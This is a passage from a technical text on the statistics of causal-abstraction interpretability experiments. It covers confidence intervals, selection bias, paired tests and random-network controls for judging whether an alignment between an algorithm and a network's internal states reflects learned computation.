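If the score drops on held-out data, the alignment may have overfitted, or it may be accurate but the network uses the mechanism only for inputs like those in the training set. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises both possibilities and warns that more powerful search methods are more capable of overfitting. It argues that a system that implements an algorithm should be able to apply it to an open-ended range of inputs. On that view, a mechanism confined to the training distribution supports a much narrower claim than "the network adds X and Y first".

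If the researcher splits the inputs at random, the training and test sets contain the same mix, so a limited mechanism lowers both scores about equally. A gap between the scores that is larger than noise would produce therefore shows overfitting. A gap that appears only when the test set contains new names, templates or values could come from either overfitting or a limited mechanism.

Suppose an alignment trained on prompts with X + Y up to 10 fails on larger sums. The researcher can then train a new alignment on both ranges together and another on the larger sums alone, and test each on fresh prompts.

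- If the joint search finds directions that work for both ranges, the original alignment was too narrow and the mechanism is general.
- If each range has an alignment that works but the joint search fails, the network may hold the sum in different directions for small and large numbers.
- If even the search on larger sums alone fails, the network probably doesn't compute X + Y at that location for those prompts.

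It also helps to check whether the network, without any swap, correctly answers the prompts on which swaps fail. If it answers incorrectly, the failures fit the pattern that Huang and colleagues exploited, in which the usual computation has broken down. If it answers correctly, the network has some way of getting the answer that the alignment misses, and only retraining the alignment can show whether that is the same mechanism in other directions.

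Another check is whether the failures follow a rule. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) group inputs by which swaps succeed, then train a classifier to predict the group of an unseen input. If it can, the boundary is not an accident of the sampled pairs. But a predictable boundary doesn't prove that there is a mechanism inside it. For one multi-task DAS alignment meant to carry a city's language, held-out IIA was only 14.3 percent overall but about 98 percent within groups of cities that share a language. Swaps within such a group should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would score about as well.

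## Putting a confidence interval on the score

A held-out score still depends on the sampled pairs and on the particular search run. A confidence interval describes how much the score would vary if the researcher repeated part of the study, so its meaning depends on which part that is.

| What varies | How to measure it | Claim the interval supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled pairs | Binomial formula | All pairs of these inputs would give a similar score |
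| Sampled inputs | Bootstrap over inputs | This alignment would score about as well on new inputs of the same kind |
| Seed of the alignment search | Repeat the search | The search would find an equally good alignment again |
| Seed of the network's training | Train several networks and search each | Networks trained this way tend to implement the algorithm |

An interval for one row of the table usually leaves out the variation in the rows below it. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) averages over three training seeds and resamples only the test problems, and it notes that its intervals therefore apply only to the networks it trained, not to new training runs.

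An interval of this kind accounts only for estimation error, so it can't show that the hypothesis is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists estimation error as one of four ways an interpretability result can fail. The other three are an explanation that fits poorly even at its best, several incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and a measurement of something other than what the claim is about. More data narrows the interval but doesn't fix any of these three problems.

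### The binomial interval

For n independent pairs, the 95 percent interval is

IIA ± 1.96 × √(IIA × (1 − IIA) / n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for ordinary language-model benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. With 500 independent pairs, the interval is plus or minus 4.0 points for a score of 70 percent and plus or minus 1.9 points for a score of 95 percent. Halving the width takes four times as many pairs.

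The simple formula fails when the score is near 0 or 100 percent. If all 500 swaps succeed, it gives an interval of zero width, as though failure were impossible. The Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 100 percent, would run from 99.2 to 100 percent. It also works for small samples. *ELISA* (2026), a genomics study, reports a Wilson interval of 4 to 62 percent for one success in five. The simple formula would give a lower limit of minus 15 percent.

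Running the same pairs again doesn't make the score more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers. IIA normally has only the first kind, because a fixed network's most probable output is the same every time you repeat a swap.

### When pairs share inputs

The binomial formula is correct if the researcher uses each input in only one pair, or draws pairs independently from a fixed pool and makes a claim only about that pool. In the addition task, for example, 500 pairs drawn at random from the million possible ones give a valid interval for the score on all million.

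Often, though, a researcher takes a small number of inputs and swaps each into every other. With 50 inputs there are 2,500 ordered pairs (including 50 self-swaps, too few to matter much). If the score is 70 percent, the formula gives plus or minus 1.8 points. But those 2,500 results come from only 50 inputs, and one unusual input affects 99 results.

Suppose a swap succeeds exactly when both inputs are of some favourable kind, such as prompts that the network handles by the proposed algorithm. If p is the share of favourable inputs in the population, the expected score is about p², so a score of 70 percent implies p = √0.70 = 0.837. The sample score is the square of p̂, the share of favourable inputs among the 50. Its uncertainty follows from that of p̂:

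SE(p̂) = √(0.837 × 0.163 / 50) = 0.052
SE(p̂²) ≈ 2p × SE(p̂) = 0.087
1.96 × 0.087 = 0.17

The true interval is therefore about plus or minus 17 points. The score is 71 percent with 42 favourable inputs, 55 percent with 37 and 88 percent with 47, and any of these counts could easily occur by chance. The 2,500 pairs carry as much information about the score as 27 independent pairs would.

Not every kind of dependence does this much damage. For input i, let g be the amount by which its success rate as a base exceeds the average, plus the same amount for its success rate as a source. Then, roughly,

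Var(score) ≈ Var(g) / n + (remaining variance) / n²

where n is the number of inputs. The second term shrinks quickly because there are n² pairs, while the first shrinks only with the number of inputs. If some inputs succeed much more often than others, the first term dominates. The table applies this to 50 inputs and a score of 70 percent.

| What decides whether a swap succeeds | 95% interval |
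|---|---|
| Chance, separately for each pair | ± 1.8 points |
| Whether the source is favourable | ± 12.7 points |
| Whether both inputs belong to the same one of two groups | ± 13.6 points |
| Whether both inputs are favourable | ± 17.1 points |

Benchmarks have a simpler version of this problem when several questions concern the same passage. Miller handles it with a clustered standard error, which allows for correlated results within a passage. On the reading benchmark DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the unclustered 0.44. Swaps are harder to cluster because each one belongs to two groups, its base and its source. In the worst case above, clustering by base alone gives an interval of about plus or minus 8.6 points, half the correct width.

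A bootstrap over inputs handles both at once:

1. Draw 50 inputs from the original 50 with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Weight each pair by the number of times its base was drawn multiplied by the number of times its source was drawn. Give pairs of an input with itself a weight of zero.
3. Compute the weighted share of successful swaps.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

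The procedure needs no new runs of the network. In the example, it gives an interval of about 55 to 88 percent. If the inputs come in families, such as translations or rewordings of one prompt, the researcher should draw whole families. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call external tools, does this because its 800 responses per condition come from only 40 scenarios in 19 families.

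Resampling whole seeds instead of individual trials can change a paper's conclusions. *Commutator Memory* (2026) tests a correction to a preference-training method on six pairs, with ten trials under each of three seeds. When it resamples the 30 trials individually, all six intervals exclude zero. When it resamples whole seeds, only three do, though no effect changes sign. Three seeds are too few for a dependable bootstrap, so even the seed-level intervals are rough. Understated uncertainty may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

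If new inputs are easy to generate, it is best to use more of them. A thousand prompts split into 500 separate pairs give an interval of plus or minus 4.0 points, whatever determines whether a swap succeeds, and require only a fifth as many swaps.

### The best of 36 scores

Pîslar and colleagues searched three subspace sizes at each of twelve layers of the addition network, which gives 36 scores for each hypothesis. The highest of 36 noisy scores is too high on average, even if each score is unbiased.

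Suppose all 36 alignments would score 70 percent on unlimited data, and the researcher tests each on 500 independent pairs. The standard error is 2.05 points, and the largest of 36 independent normal values is on average 2.12 standard errors above the mean. The best score would therefore average about 74.3 percent. The binomial interval around that score would run from 70.5 to 78.1 percent and exclude the true value. If every alignment were at a floor of 50 percent, there would be a 60 percent chance that at least one interval was entirely above it. Neighbouring layers usually have correlated scores, and testing all 36 alignments on the same pairs correlates them further, so the actual bias is smaller than these figures suggest.

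*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates such a search on a BERT model with random weights. It looks for correlations between the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences and the principal components of each layer's activations. Several correlations pass the usual 5 percent threshold, although correcting for the number of tests should remove them.

To avoid this bias, the researcher can fit the alignments on training pairs, choose the layer and size on validation pairs, and compute the score and its interval on test pairs. The three sets should share no inputs. The researcher should report the test score, which will usually be a little lower than the winning validation score. A researcher who wants to show all 36 test scores can instead widen the intervals. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, raises the multiplier from 1.96 to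 3.20 and widens the interval from plus or minus 4.0 points to plus or minus 6.6.

Resampling test inputs after selection doesn't correct selection bias. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports this limitation. Its 1,000 bootstrap samples keep the selected attention heads fixed, so its confidence intervals are conditional on that selection.

A method can also reduce the number of choices the researcher has to make. Ordinary DAS needs a manual search over subspace sizes. In their Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues replaced that search with a mask whose size is learned during training and determines how many coordinates to swap. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the token.

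### Maximum or mean over seeds

Papers differ in how they summarise searches from different seeds. The original DAS paper reported the best of three. Sutter and colleagues drew their main bars at the maximum of ten runs and marked the mean with its 95 percent interval on the same plot, but some of their other plots show only a maximum or only a mean over five seeds.

A good argument for reporting the maximum score across seeds is that the hypothesis only claims that a suitable alignment exists. One successful search can establish this, while a failed search may only have stopped too early. If three seeds score 70, 71 and 93 percent, the mean of 78 describes none of the alignments. However, the maximum rises with the number of seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of three is on average 2.5 points above the mean and the best of ten is 4.6 points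 above it. Maxima over different numbers of seeds are therefore not directly comparable.

It is better to choose the seed on validation data, as with the layer, and report the test score of the chosen alignment. A paper should also list the other seeds' scores, because they show how reliably the search succeeds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) goes further for its classifiers of internal states, giving intervals that estimate how much the test error would vary if the researchers trained another 100 seeds and again picked the best. These intervals are typically wider than those that reflect only the finite test set, so a binomial interval would have left out the larger source of noise.

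For the mean over k seeds, the usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus t × s/√k, where s is the standard deviation between seeds and t depends on k. With three seeds, t is 4.303 and the half-width is about 2.5 standard deviations, compared with about 0.7 standard deviations for ten seeds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works through a three-seed case in which the differences between two methods are 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The same method does better on all three seeds, yet the interval for the mean difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069. An exact test that flips the signs of the differences can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25 with three seeds, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six seeds.

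Claims about a kind of network also need evidence from several trained networks. Sutter and colleagues repeated their indirect-object experiment on five copies of Pythia-410m trained from different seeds. Their non-linear map aligned perfectly with three of them. A fourth never learned the task. The fifth learned it, but the search found no good alignment, and they suspect the search failed. Since three of the four networks that learned the task aligned, the Wilson interval for the share of such networks that would align is 30 to 95 percent. It takes several searches on each network to tell a failed search from a network that works differently.

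### Does the search find the same thing again?

Two searches can find different directions that reach the same score. So far, the main studies of this instability concern circuit discovery, the search for a small set of a network's connections that accounts for a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of inputs and measure how much it changes.

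Researchers calculated the exact causal effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for each input separately. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, and with a popular fast approximation it often exceeded the mean. They then reran the discovery procedure on 100 bootstrap samples. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either, a measure called the Jaccard index. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks.

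New datasets of the same type gave a higher overlap, 0.790, and reworded prompts gave 0.799. Surprisingly, resampling old data changed the circuits more than drawing new data did. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample repeats some inputs and omits about 37 percent of them, so the search uses fewer distinct inputs. The averages for reworded prompts also cover fewer tasks, because Méloux and colleagues didn't reword the subject-verb agreement prompts.

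Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that wording matters much more. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They saw similar dependence on templates in two other tasks. They compared circuits for single prompts, whereas the other study compared circuits for whole datasets. An average over many templates can be stable even when the network handles each template differently.

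Wu, Tonin and Cevher also developed a better way of scoring connections. With it, circuits from different samples of the same template were at least as similar as before. Better estimation can therefore reduce sampling noise, but it won't remove a real difference between templates. For IIA, a narrow interval from one template supports a claim about that template only, and a score pooled across templates needs a breakdown by template.

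Neither study measured IIA, and a circuit can change a great deal when a few connections lie close to the cut-off. Their method carries over to DAS, though. A researcher can rerun the search on resampled training inputs or with new seeds and compare the subspaces. If R₁ and R₂ hold the k swapped directions from two runs, then

overlap = ‖R₁R₂ᵀ‖² / k

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.06 for two random 256-dimensional subspaces of the addition network's 4,608-dimensional state. High scores with low overlap would mean that the score is reproducible but the location is not. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. No comparable threshold for subspaces follows from their data.

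### Comparing two high-level models on the same pairs

Suppose two high-level models, each with its own alignment, score 95 and 93 percent on the same 1,000 base-source pairs. If we treat the scores as independent, the confidence interval for their difference is 2 plus or minus 2.1 points, which includes zero. But this calculation doesn't account for both scores coming from the same pairs.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
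|---|---|---|
| First model right | 910 | 40 |
| First model wrong | 20 | 30 |

On 940 pairs the models are both right or both wrong, so only the other 60 help to separate them. If neither model were better, each of the 60 would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test compares the 40–20 split with that expectation:

z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.58

The two-sided p-value is about 0.01, and the paired interval for the difference is 0.5 to 3.5 points. Pairing makes the comparison more precise because the two models tend to fail on the same pairs.

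The coin-toss argument requires the 60 pairs to be independent. If they came in groups of four that shared an input, and all four pairs in a group always favoured the same model, there would be only 15 independent tosses, split 10 to 5, and z would fall to 1.29. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, has a similar problem because it runs each test scene three times. It warns that McNemar's p-values may be too small and relies instead on a bootstrap that keeps each scene's runs together.

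For swaps, the researcher can use the bootstrap over inputs described above and compute the difference between the two models' scores in each sample. Both models must use the same resampled inputs, as *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) does when comparing systems, or the advantage of pairing is lost.

Both the test and this bootstrap treat the two alignments as fixed. A z of 2.58 is evidence that one alignment predicts swaps better than the other, but if a new seed typically moves either score by 3 points, the order could reverse on the next search. To compare the hypotheses themselves, the researcher has to repeat the search for both models, with the same number of seeds and the same selection procedure, and check whether the difference persists.

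## Running the same search on a random network

A score can stay high on new inputs and have a narrow interval around it, yet still come mostly from the search. DAS is an optimiser, and with enough freedom it can make a network behave as though it followed an algorithm the network never learned. To find out how much the search contributes, a researcher can run it on a network with random weights. That network has no trained mechanism, so any score the search reaches there comes from the architecture, the data and the alignment map.

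### The procedure and its rank test

The control works only if everything except the weights stays the same:

1. Build a network with the same architecture, and draw its weights from the distribution that supplied the trained network's initial weights.
2. Run the alignment search with the same kind of map, training pairs, number of training steps and number of seeds.
3. Choose the layer, subspace size and seed by the same rule, on the same validation pairs.
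4. Score the chosen alignment on the same test pairs.
5. Repeat this for N random networks and count how many of them, k, score at least as high as the trained network.

The p-value is then

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

If training had made no difference to the score, the trained network would be one more draw from the same distribution, and each of the N + 1 networks would be equally likely to score highest. With 19 random networks, none of which scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/20, or 0.05. With 99, p can fall to 0.01. With five, it can't fall below 0.17, which is well above the usual 0.05 threshold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the same formula for interpretability methods in general and notes that it is valid for any number of random networks, so a small N doesn't produce more false positives.

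The third step is easy to get wrong. If the trained network's score is the best of 36 combinations of layer and subspace size, but each random network gets a single run at one layer, the trained network has 36 times as many chances to score high. Taking the best of 36 for every network removes this advantage without any further correction. A researcher who wants a separate verdict on each combination needs a Bonferroni correction, and p can reach 0.05/36 only with at least 719 random networks. Taking the best of 36 requires far less computation, though running 36 searches on each of 19 random networks still adds 684 searches.

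The p-value depends only on ranks, so a report should also give the random networks' scores. These examples are invented:

| Trained network | 19 random networks | k | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 to 14% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 58 to 69% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 55 to 78%, three at 70% or more | 3 | 0.20 |
| 100% | all 100% | 19 | 1.00 |

The first two rows have the same p-value, but in the second row the search gets most of the way to 70 percent on a random network. In the last row the map alone can produce a perfect score, so the trained network's perfect score is no evidence for the algorithm.

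### Why an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with any network

The last row describes a real possibility. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. **Countable inputs.** One could list all possible inputs, as with finite strings of text or images made of pixels.
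2. **No lost information.** At every layer, different inputs produce different internal states.
3. **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that makes the later layers give that answer.
4. **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
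5. **Correct answers.** The network solves the task on every input.

The map built in the proof works like a lookup table. It rewrites each prompt's internal state in new coordinates, each of which is enough on its own to identify the whole prompt. Such coordinates exist because there are only countably many states to label and uncountably many real numbers to label them with. In the addition task, one coordinate stands for P, the sum of X and Y. With base (2, 3, 4) and source (5, 1, 7), the swap copies that coordinate from the source into the base.

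After the swap, the P coordinate identifies (5, 1, 7) and the other coordinates identify (2, 3, 4). No ordinary input produces this combination, so the internal state it corresponds to is not yet fixed. The map can send it to any state that makes the later layers output 10, and by the third assumption at least one exists. Because a network's output changes continuously with its state, all states close enough to that one also give 10, so there are always unused states to choose from. The same construction works for each of the 999,000 pairs in which base and source differ. It would work equally well if the algorithm predicted 12 or 3 instead of 10 in this example.

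The map in this construction contains the algorithm's predictions, and the network only outputs them. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires perfect knowledge of both the hidden states and the later layers.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover random networks, because they normally fail the task and so violate the fifth assumption. But the construction needs that assumption only when an input serves as its own source. The swap then changes nothing, so the network's ordinary answer has to be correct. On every other pair, the map determines the output. In the addition task, self-swaps make up 1,000 of the million pairs, so a random network that met the first four assumptions could score at least 99.9 percent.

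Random networks meet the second assumption surprisingly well. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different states to different inputs at every layer. A random network therefore keeps information about its input but does no useful computation on it, and an alignment map that can compute will do that computation instead.

The third assumption is less certain for language models, because some architectures may be unable to make certain words the most probable output, though this seems to be rare in practice. Both proofs also assume real numbers of unlimited precision, and so uncountably many states, while a computer stores each activation in a few bytes. Experiments are needed to determine what happens at finite precision and what gradient descent can find in a few thousand steps.

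### What happens with maps that can be trained

Sutter and colleagues compared three families of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a greedy search picks which ones to swap, one at a time. The linear map is the orthogonal matrix used in ordinary DAS. The third is a RevNet, the reversible neural network from their experiment with new names. A deeper or wider RevNet gives a more flexible map.

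Their first test used the hierarchical equality task, with four random numbers for each object. The network was a small one with three layers of 16 neurons, and it solved the task almost perfectly after training. They tested three algorithms:

- **Both equality relations** computes whether each pair is equal, stores both results and then compares them.
- **Left equality relation** stores only whether the left pair is equal and does the rest in one step.
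- **Identity of first argument** copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step.

On the trained network, the identity map generally did worst. The linear map reproduced the pattern Geiger and colleagues found with DAS in 2023, with high scores for the two equality algorithms in early layers and a sharp drop in the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the drop disappeared and scores were close to perfect in every layer of the trained network. The linear map's scores had suggested where in the network the equalities were available, but the more flexible RevNet's scores did not.

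For the algorithm with both equalities, they then varied the map's complexity and the amount of training, intervening at the first layer and swapping eight dimensions per variable. With the most complex map, the IIA was above 80 percent before the network was trained. Simpler maps gradually caught up as training went on. On the trained network, the score of a one-layer RevNet also rose with its width and with the number of swapped dimensions, so a control has to use the same width and swap the same number of dimensions.

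The third algorithm stayed at about 50 percent under every map. Further experiments suggested that the hidden states do encode the first object, and Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the RevNet's limited capacity. A map powerful enough to align an untrained network with one algorithm failed to align a trained network with another, so the flexible maps that people train in practice are permissive but do not fit every algorithm.

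The language-model experiment again used the indirect-object task and the name-order algorithm, with swaps at the middle layer of Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger sizes learn the task, but with a deep enough RevNet the alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

A random Pythia model can't work out the order of the names or use it to choose between them. The map therefore had to extract the names and their order from the state, then produce a new state that the random later layers would turn into the right name. This is the theorem's construction on a smaller scale, except that gradient descent found the map, and the map also worked on unseen sentences about the same people.

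The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models scored lower than their random counterparts. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, these small models' internal states become confined to a narrow range of directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract. A researcher therefore shouldn't assume that a random network will score lowest.

For the 410-million-parameter model they followed the score through training. The model begins to learn the task at around step 3,000.

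| Map | IIA in the course of training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's accuracy and comes close to 100% at the end |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Reaches 100% as training advances |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly near 100%, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near 100% throughout, including before training |

The dip may come from a phase in which the model mostly predicts common words regardless of context, so that changing its hidden state has less effect on the output.

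We can't tell from the eight-layer map's score whether this model has learned the task, but we can tell a good deal from the linear map's. Even so, the linear map's IIA was higher than the model's own accuracy at some points, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that this map may also partly learn the task. A small excess can have another cause, because a swap sometimes puts a network in a better state than its ordinary input does, as Wu and colleagues suggested for Alpaca. The random-network control can help separate the two explanations. If linear maps score near the floor on random networks, the map isn't solving the task on its own.

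### Two replies to the theorem

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, while a researcher sees only the maps that a search finds from limited data. Sutter and colleagues accept this and say that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned or that it will work on new inputs.

Their own experiments go against the reply in some cases and support it in others. The maps that aligned random Pythia models were learned and worked on test data, and in the hierarchical equality task the search found a map that scored above 80 percent on an untrained network. In support of the reply, no map they trained worked for the identity of the first argument, and the map for the random Pythia model failed when the training and test names were entirely different. Whether a misleading alignment is learnable depends on the map, the task, the amount of data and the held-out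 test. Since no general argument will settle the question for a particular study, the closest thing to an answer comes from running the same search on random networks.

The other reply defends the restriction to linear maps. If networks store the variables they use along directions, then a linear map is the right tool, and a RevNet that finds something else is performing a computation that no later layer of the network performs. On this view, linearity is a substantive assumption about how networks represent information, not an arbitrary cap on the map's power, and we should read a DAS result as conditional on it.

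The Pythia results fit this view, since the linear score followed the model's learning and the eight-layer RevNet's score did not. Sutter and colleagues say this might incline people towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't formalize the intuition. They also cite work that found non-linear representations in trained networks, such as days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear search could miss or distort a variable stored this way, and because it assumes linearity, its results can't be evidence for linearity.

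Even a linear map can be powerful if it has enough adjustable numbers. Choosing an eight-dimensional subspace of a 16-neuron layer means setting 64 numbers, whereas choosing a 256-dimensional subspace in the addition network means setting about a million. With a million adjustable numbers, a linear map may well find directions in a random network that happen to push the output the right way, and a control is the only way to check whether it does.

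Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the linear assumption there is no principled way to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity. A partial answer is to run maps of increasing complexity on trained and random networks and plot the scores against complexity. If the trained network scores well above the floor while the random networks stay near it, the score reflects something that training produced. The map is too powerful to be informative if both score near 100 percent. This comparison rules out maps that are too powerful, but it doesn't show that a weaker map is the right one. A researcher who uses random networks to choose the complexity should draw new ones for the rank test, or the choice will favour the trained network.

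### Linear searches on untrained networks

Geiger and colleagues had already tried DAS on untrained networks in their 2023 paper. The IIA rose once the hidden layer was very large, even though the map was linear. A wider layer has more random directions, and the search only has to find a few that have the desired effect on the output.

Wu and colleagues ran the control at a much larger scale, after reviewers questioned whether IIA was well calibrated. Alpaca is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, so they ran their version of DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random weights. This network got almost none of the price questions right, because it didn't answer "yes" or "no". The alignments still scored between 0 and 69 percent, depending on the token. Always giving the most common label would have scored 66 percent.

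The best alignments found directions that shifted probability onto "yes" or "no". Wu and colleagues could also find directions that shifted it onto "dog" and "give". The search could therefore make a random network produce particular words, but not the correct one for each input. Alpaca's best scores for the two boundary hypotheses were considerably higher, at 90 and 86 percent.

They then tested the random network's alignment on the prompt changes that Alpaca's alignments had generalized to, such as a new price range or an irrelevant sentence at the start. Alpaca's best IIA had been 95 percent on the new price range and 83 percent with the added sentences. The random network's IIA dropped to 0. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would have scored higher, so the network must have gone back to producing unrelated words. Even the shift towards the two labels was therefore specific to the training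 prompts.

The alignment's score also dropped to 0 on a second random LLaMA-7B, but that result is weaker evidence. There is no reason to expect networks with different random weights to share directions, and an alignment from one trained network could fail on another for the same reason.

The experiment is small for a rank test, since one random network can't give a p-value below 0.5. Wu and colleagues report only one search target, the network's first layer, whereas the Alpaca scores are the best over seven layers and many tokens. The random network's 69 percent is useful mainly as a warning, because it is one point below Alpaca's best score for the midpoint hypothesis and three points below its best for the bracket-identity hypothesis, and Wu and colleagues rejected both hypotheses. They also expect very large models to be more prone to chance alignments of this kind.

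### Testing against randomised computation

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the task, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The paper uses "dead salmon" to mean a full interpretability analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

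*Dead Salmons* proposes testing findings against randomised computation. A researcher picks a statistic that measures how well an explanation fits (for causal abstraction this would be the IIA), runs the same method on a family of randomised networks and applies the rank formula. The paper credits the closest earlier version to Shi and colleagues, who in 2024 added hypothesis tests to the usual criteria for circuits, such as faithfulness. A circuit is faithful if the output stays the same when one disables everything outside it. *Dead Salmons* extends the testing to other kinds of explanation, including alignments between algorithms and parts of a network.

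The demonstrations use probes instead of swaps, but they show how much the baseline matters. In one, linear probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's internal states. At every layer, probes on the trained model did much better than guessing. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, though their advantage rose in the later layers.

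In another test, probes had to recognise parts of speech, and only the middle layers of the trained model beat the random copies. The other layers can still contain grammatical information, since much of it is present in the words themselves and survives random layers. Comparing the probes with guessing therefore attributes to the network structure that was already in its input. Training can explain only the amount by which the trained network exceeds the random ones.

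Likewise, an alignment's IIA can be well above the floor but no higher than the random networks' IIA, as happened with the eight-layer RevNet on the 410-million-parameter Pythia. A careful study therefore reports the random networks' scores as well as the floor.

Such artefacts can remain even when the comparison uses fully random weights, although *Dead Salmons* says they cannot. A test at the 5 percent level lets through one false result in 20 on average, and more if the researcher tries several hypotheses and reports the one that passed. The test also protects only against the explanation that the score would be just as high without training.

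### Other networks to compare with

A network with fully random weights differs from a trained one in many ways at once. The trained network has learned which words are common, its weights have a different spread, and it answers in the right format. Other comparison networks differ from the trained one in fewer of these ways, and each helps answer a narrower question.

| Comparison network | What it keeps | Question it answers |
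|---|---|---|
| New random weights | Architecture and initial weight scale | Did training matter at all? |
| Shuffled trained weights | The size of the trained weights | Does their arrangement matter? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers above | What the model learned about single words | Was the effect already in the word vectors? |
| One layer or block reset | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on that block? |
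| Early checkpoint | Part of the training run | Did the alignment appear along with the ability? |
| Trained network that fails the task | General training on similar data | Is the alignment tied to this ability? |

Training often makes a few weights very large, and a swap in such a network may change the output more easily than in one with fresh random weights. Researchers can control for this by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the large values but destroys the learned computation. If a trained network scores higher than fresh random networks but not shuffled ones, its score may be due to the size of its weights.

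*Dead Salmons* gives an example of the third comparison. Its probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the internal states of Pythia-160m. Probes on the word vectors at the bottom already predicted fairly well, with an R² of about 0.45 (1 is perfect). The paper kept these vectors but gave the layers above them random weights, and R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers instead raised it slightly above the level of the word vectors. A comparison with a fully random network would not have revealed that most of the geography was already in the word vectors.

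Early checkpoints are the most revealing comparison for a study of learning, as the curves for the 410-million-parameter Pythia show. The rank formula doesn't suit them, because checkpoints from one training run resemble each other and come in a fixed order, so 20 checkpoints with lower scores are much weaker evidence than 20 independent networks. A plot of IIA against accuracy over the whole run is better. If IIA is high long before the network can do the task, the high score probably comes from the map.

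A trained network that fails the task controls for whatever a network gains from training on ordinary text. Sutter and colleagues use the smaller Pythia models this way, and their RevNet could align the algorithm with those models too. Failing the task doesn't prove that a model lacks the variable, since it might track the order of the names and still be unable to use it. But if swaps produce the right name far more often than the model does on its own, the map must be adding something.

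The random rotations that *Dead Salmons* also lists need care with DAS. If a researcher rotates the state at one layer and undoes the rotation before the next, DAS can absorb the change into its own matrix, and the best possible score stays the same. The rotation works as a control only if the later layers receive the rotated state, which keeps the information from the earlier layers intact but prevents the later ones from using it in the usual way. *Dead Salmons* notes that some of these controls take a single forward pass or less. This is true for methods that don't fit anything to the network, but DAS needs a new search for every comparison network.

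### What a trained network's advantage leaves open

Suppose the addition network scores higher than all 19 random networks on the hypothesis that it computes X + Y first. That could be simply because the trained network can add and the random ones can't. Even the trivial model would probably pass this test, because a random network doesn't compute a correct answer that the swap could copy.

The same holds for hypotheses that contradict each other. In the early layers, where a trained network may still hold X, Y and Z separately, X + Y and Y + Z would both score close to 100 percent and beat every random network. *Dead Salmons* notes more generally that a high IIA for one explanation doesn't rule out a high IIA for an incompatible one.

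A stricter comparison would use a network that also solves the task but has untrained lower layers. For example, a researcher could freeze random weights up to the layer under study and train only the layers above it until the network solves the addition problems. If the search does equally well on this network, the original network's lower layers need not have computed X + Y. If the search does better on the original, the original's lower layers have learned something that helps the swaps succeed, which could be X + Y, Y + Z or just a tidier way of storing the three numbers.

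## Running the same search for a random variable or subspace

Tests on random, untrained networks show how high the search can score without training, but not whether it would score just as well on the trained network with a meaningless target. Four further controls keep the trained network and change the target or location of the search.

### Arbitrary output labels

A swap can change the output only if the source and base differ in what is copied and that difference can affect the output. To test the second condition alone, the researcher keeps the classes of the real task, such as the gender of a name, but replaces the words the network should produce with unrelated ones, such as "dog", and trains a new alignment. No mechanism in the network links a name's gender to "dog", so any effect of the new alignment comes from the search.

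*CausalGym* built this control into its score. Its 29 tasks use pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and need different next words, such as "John walked because" (he) and "Jane walked because" (she). In the control version, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". The effect of one swap is a log odds-ratio:

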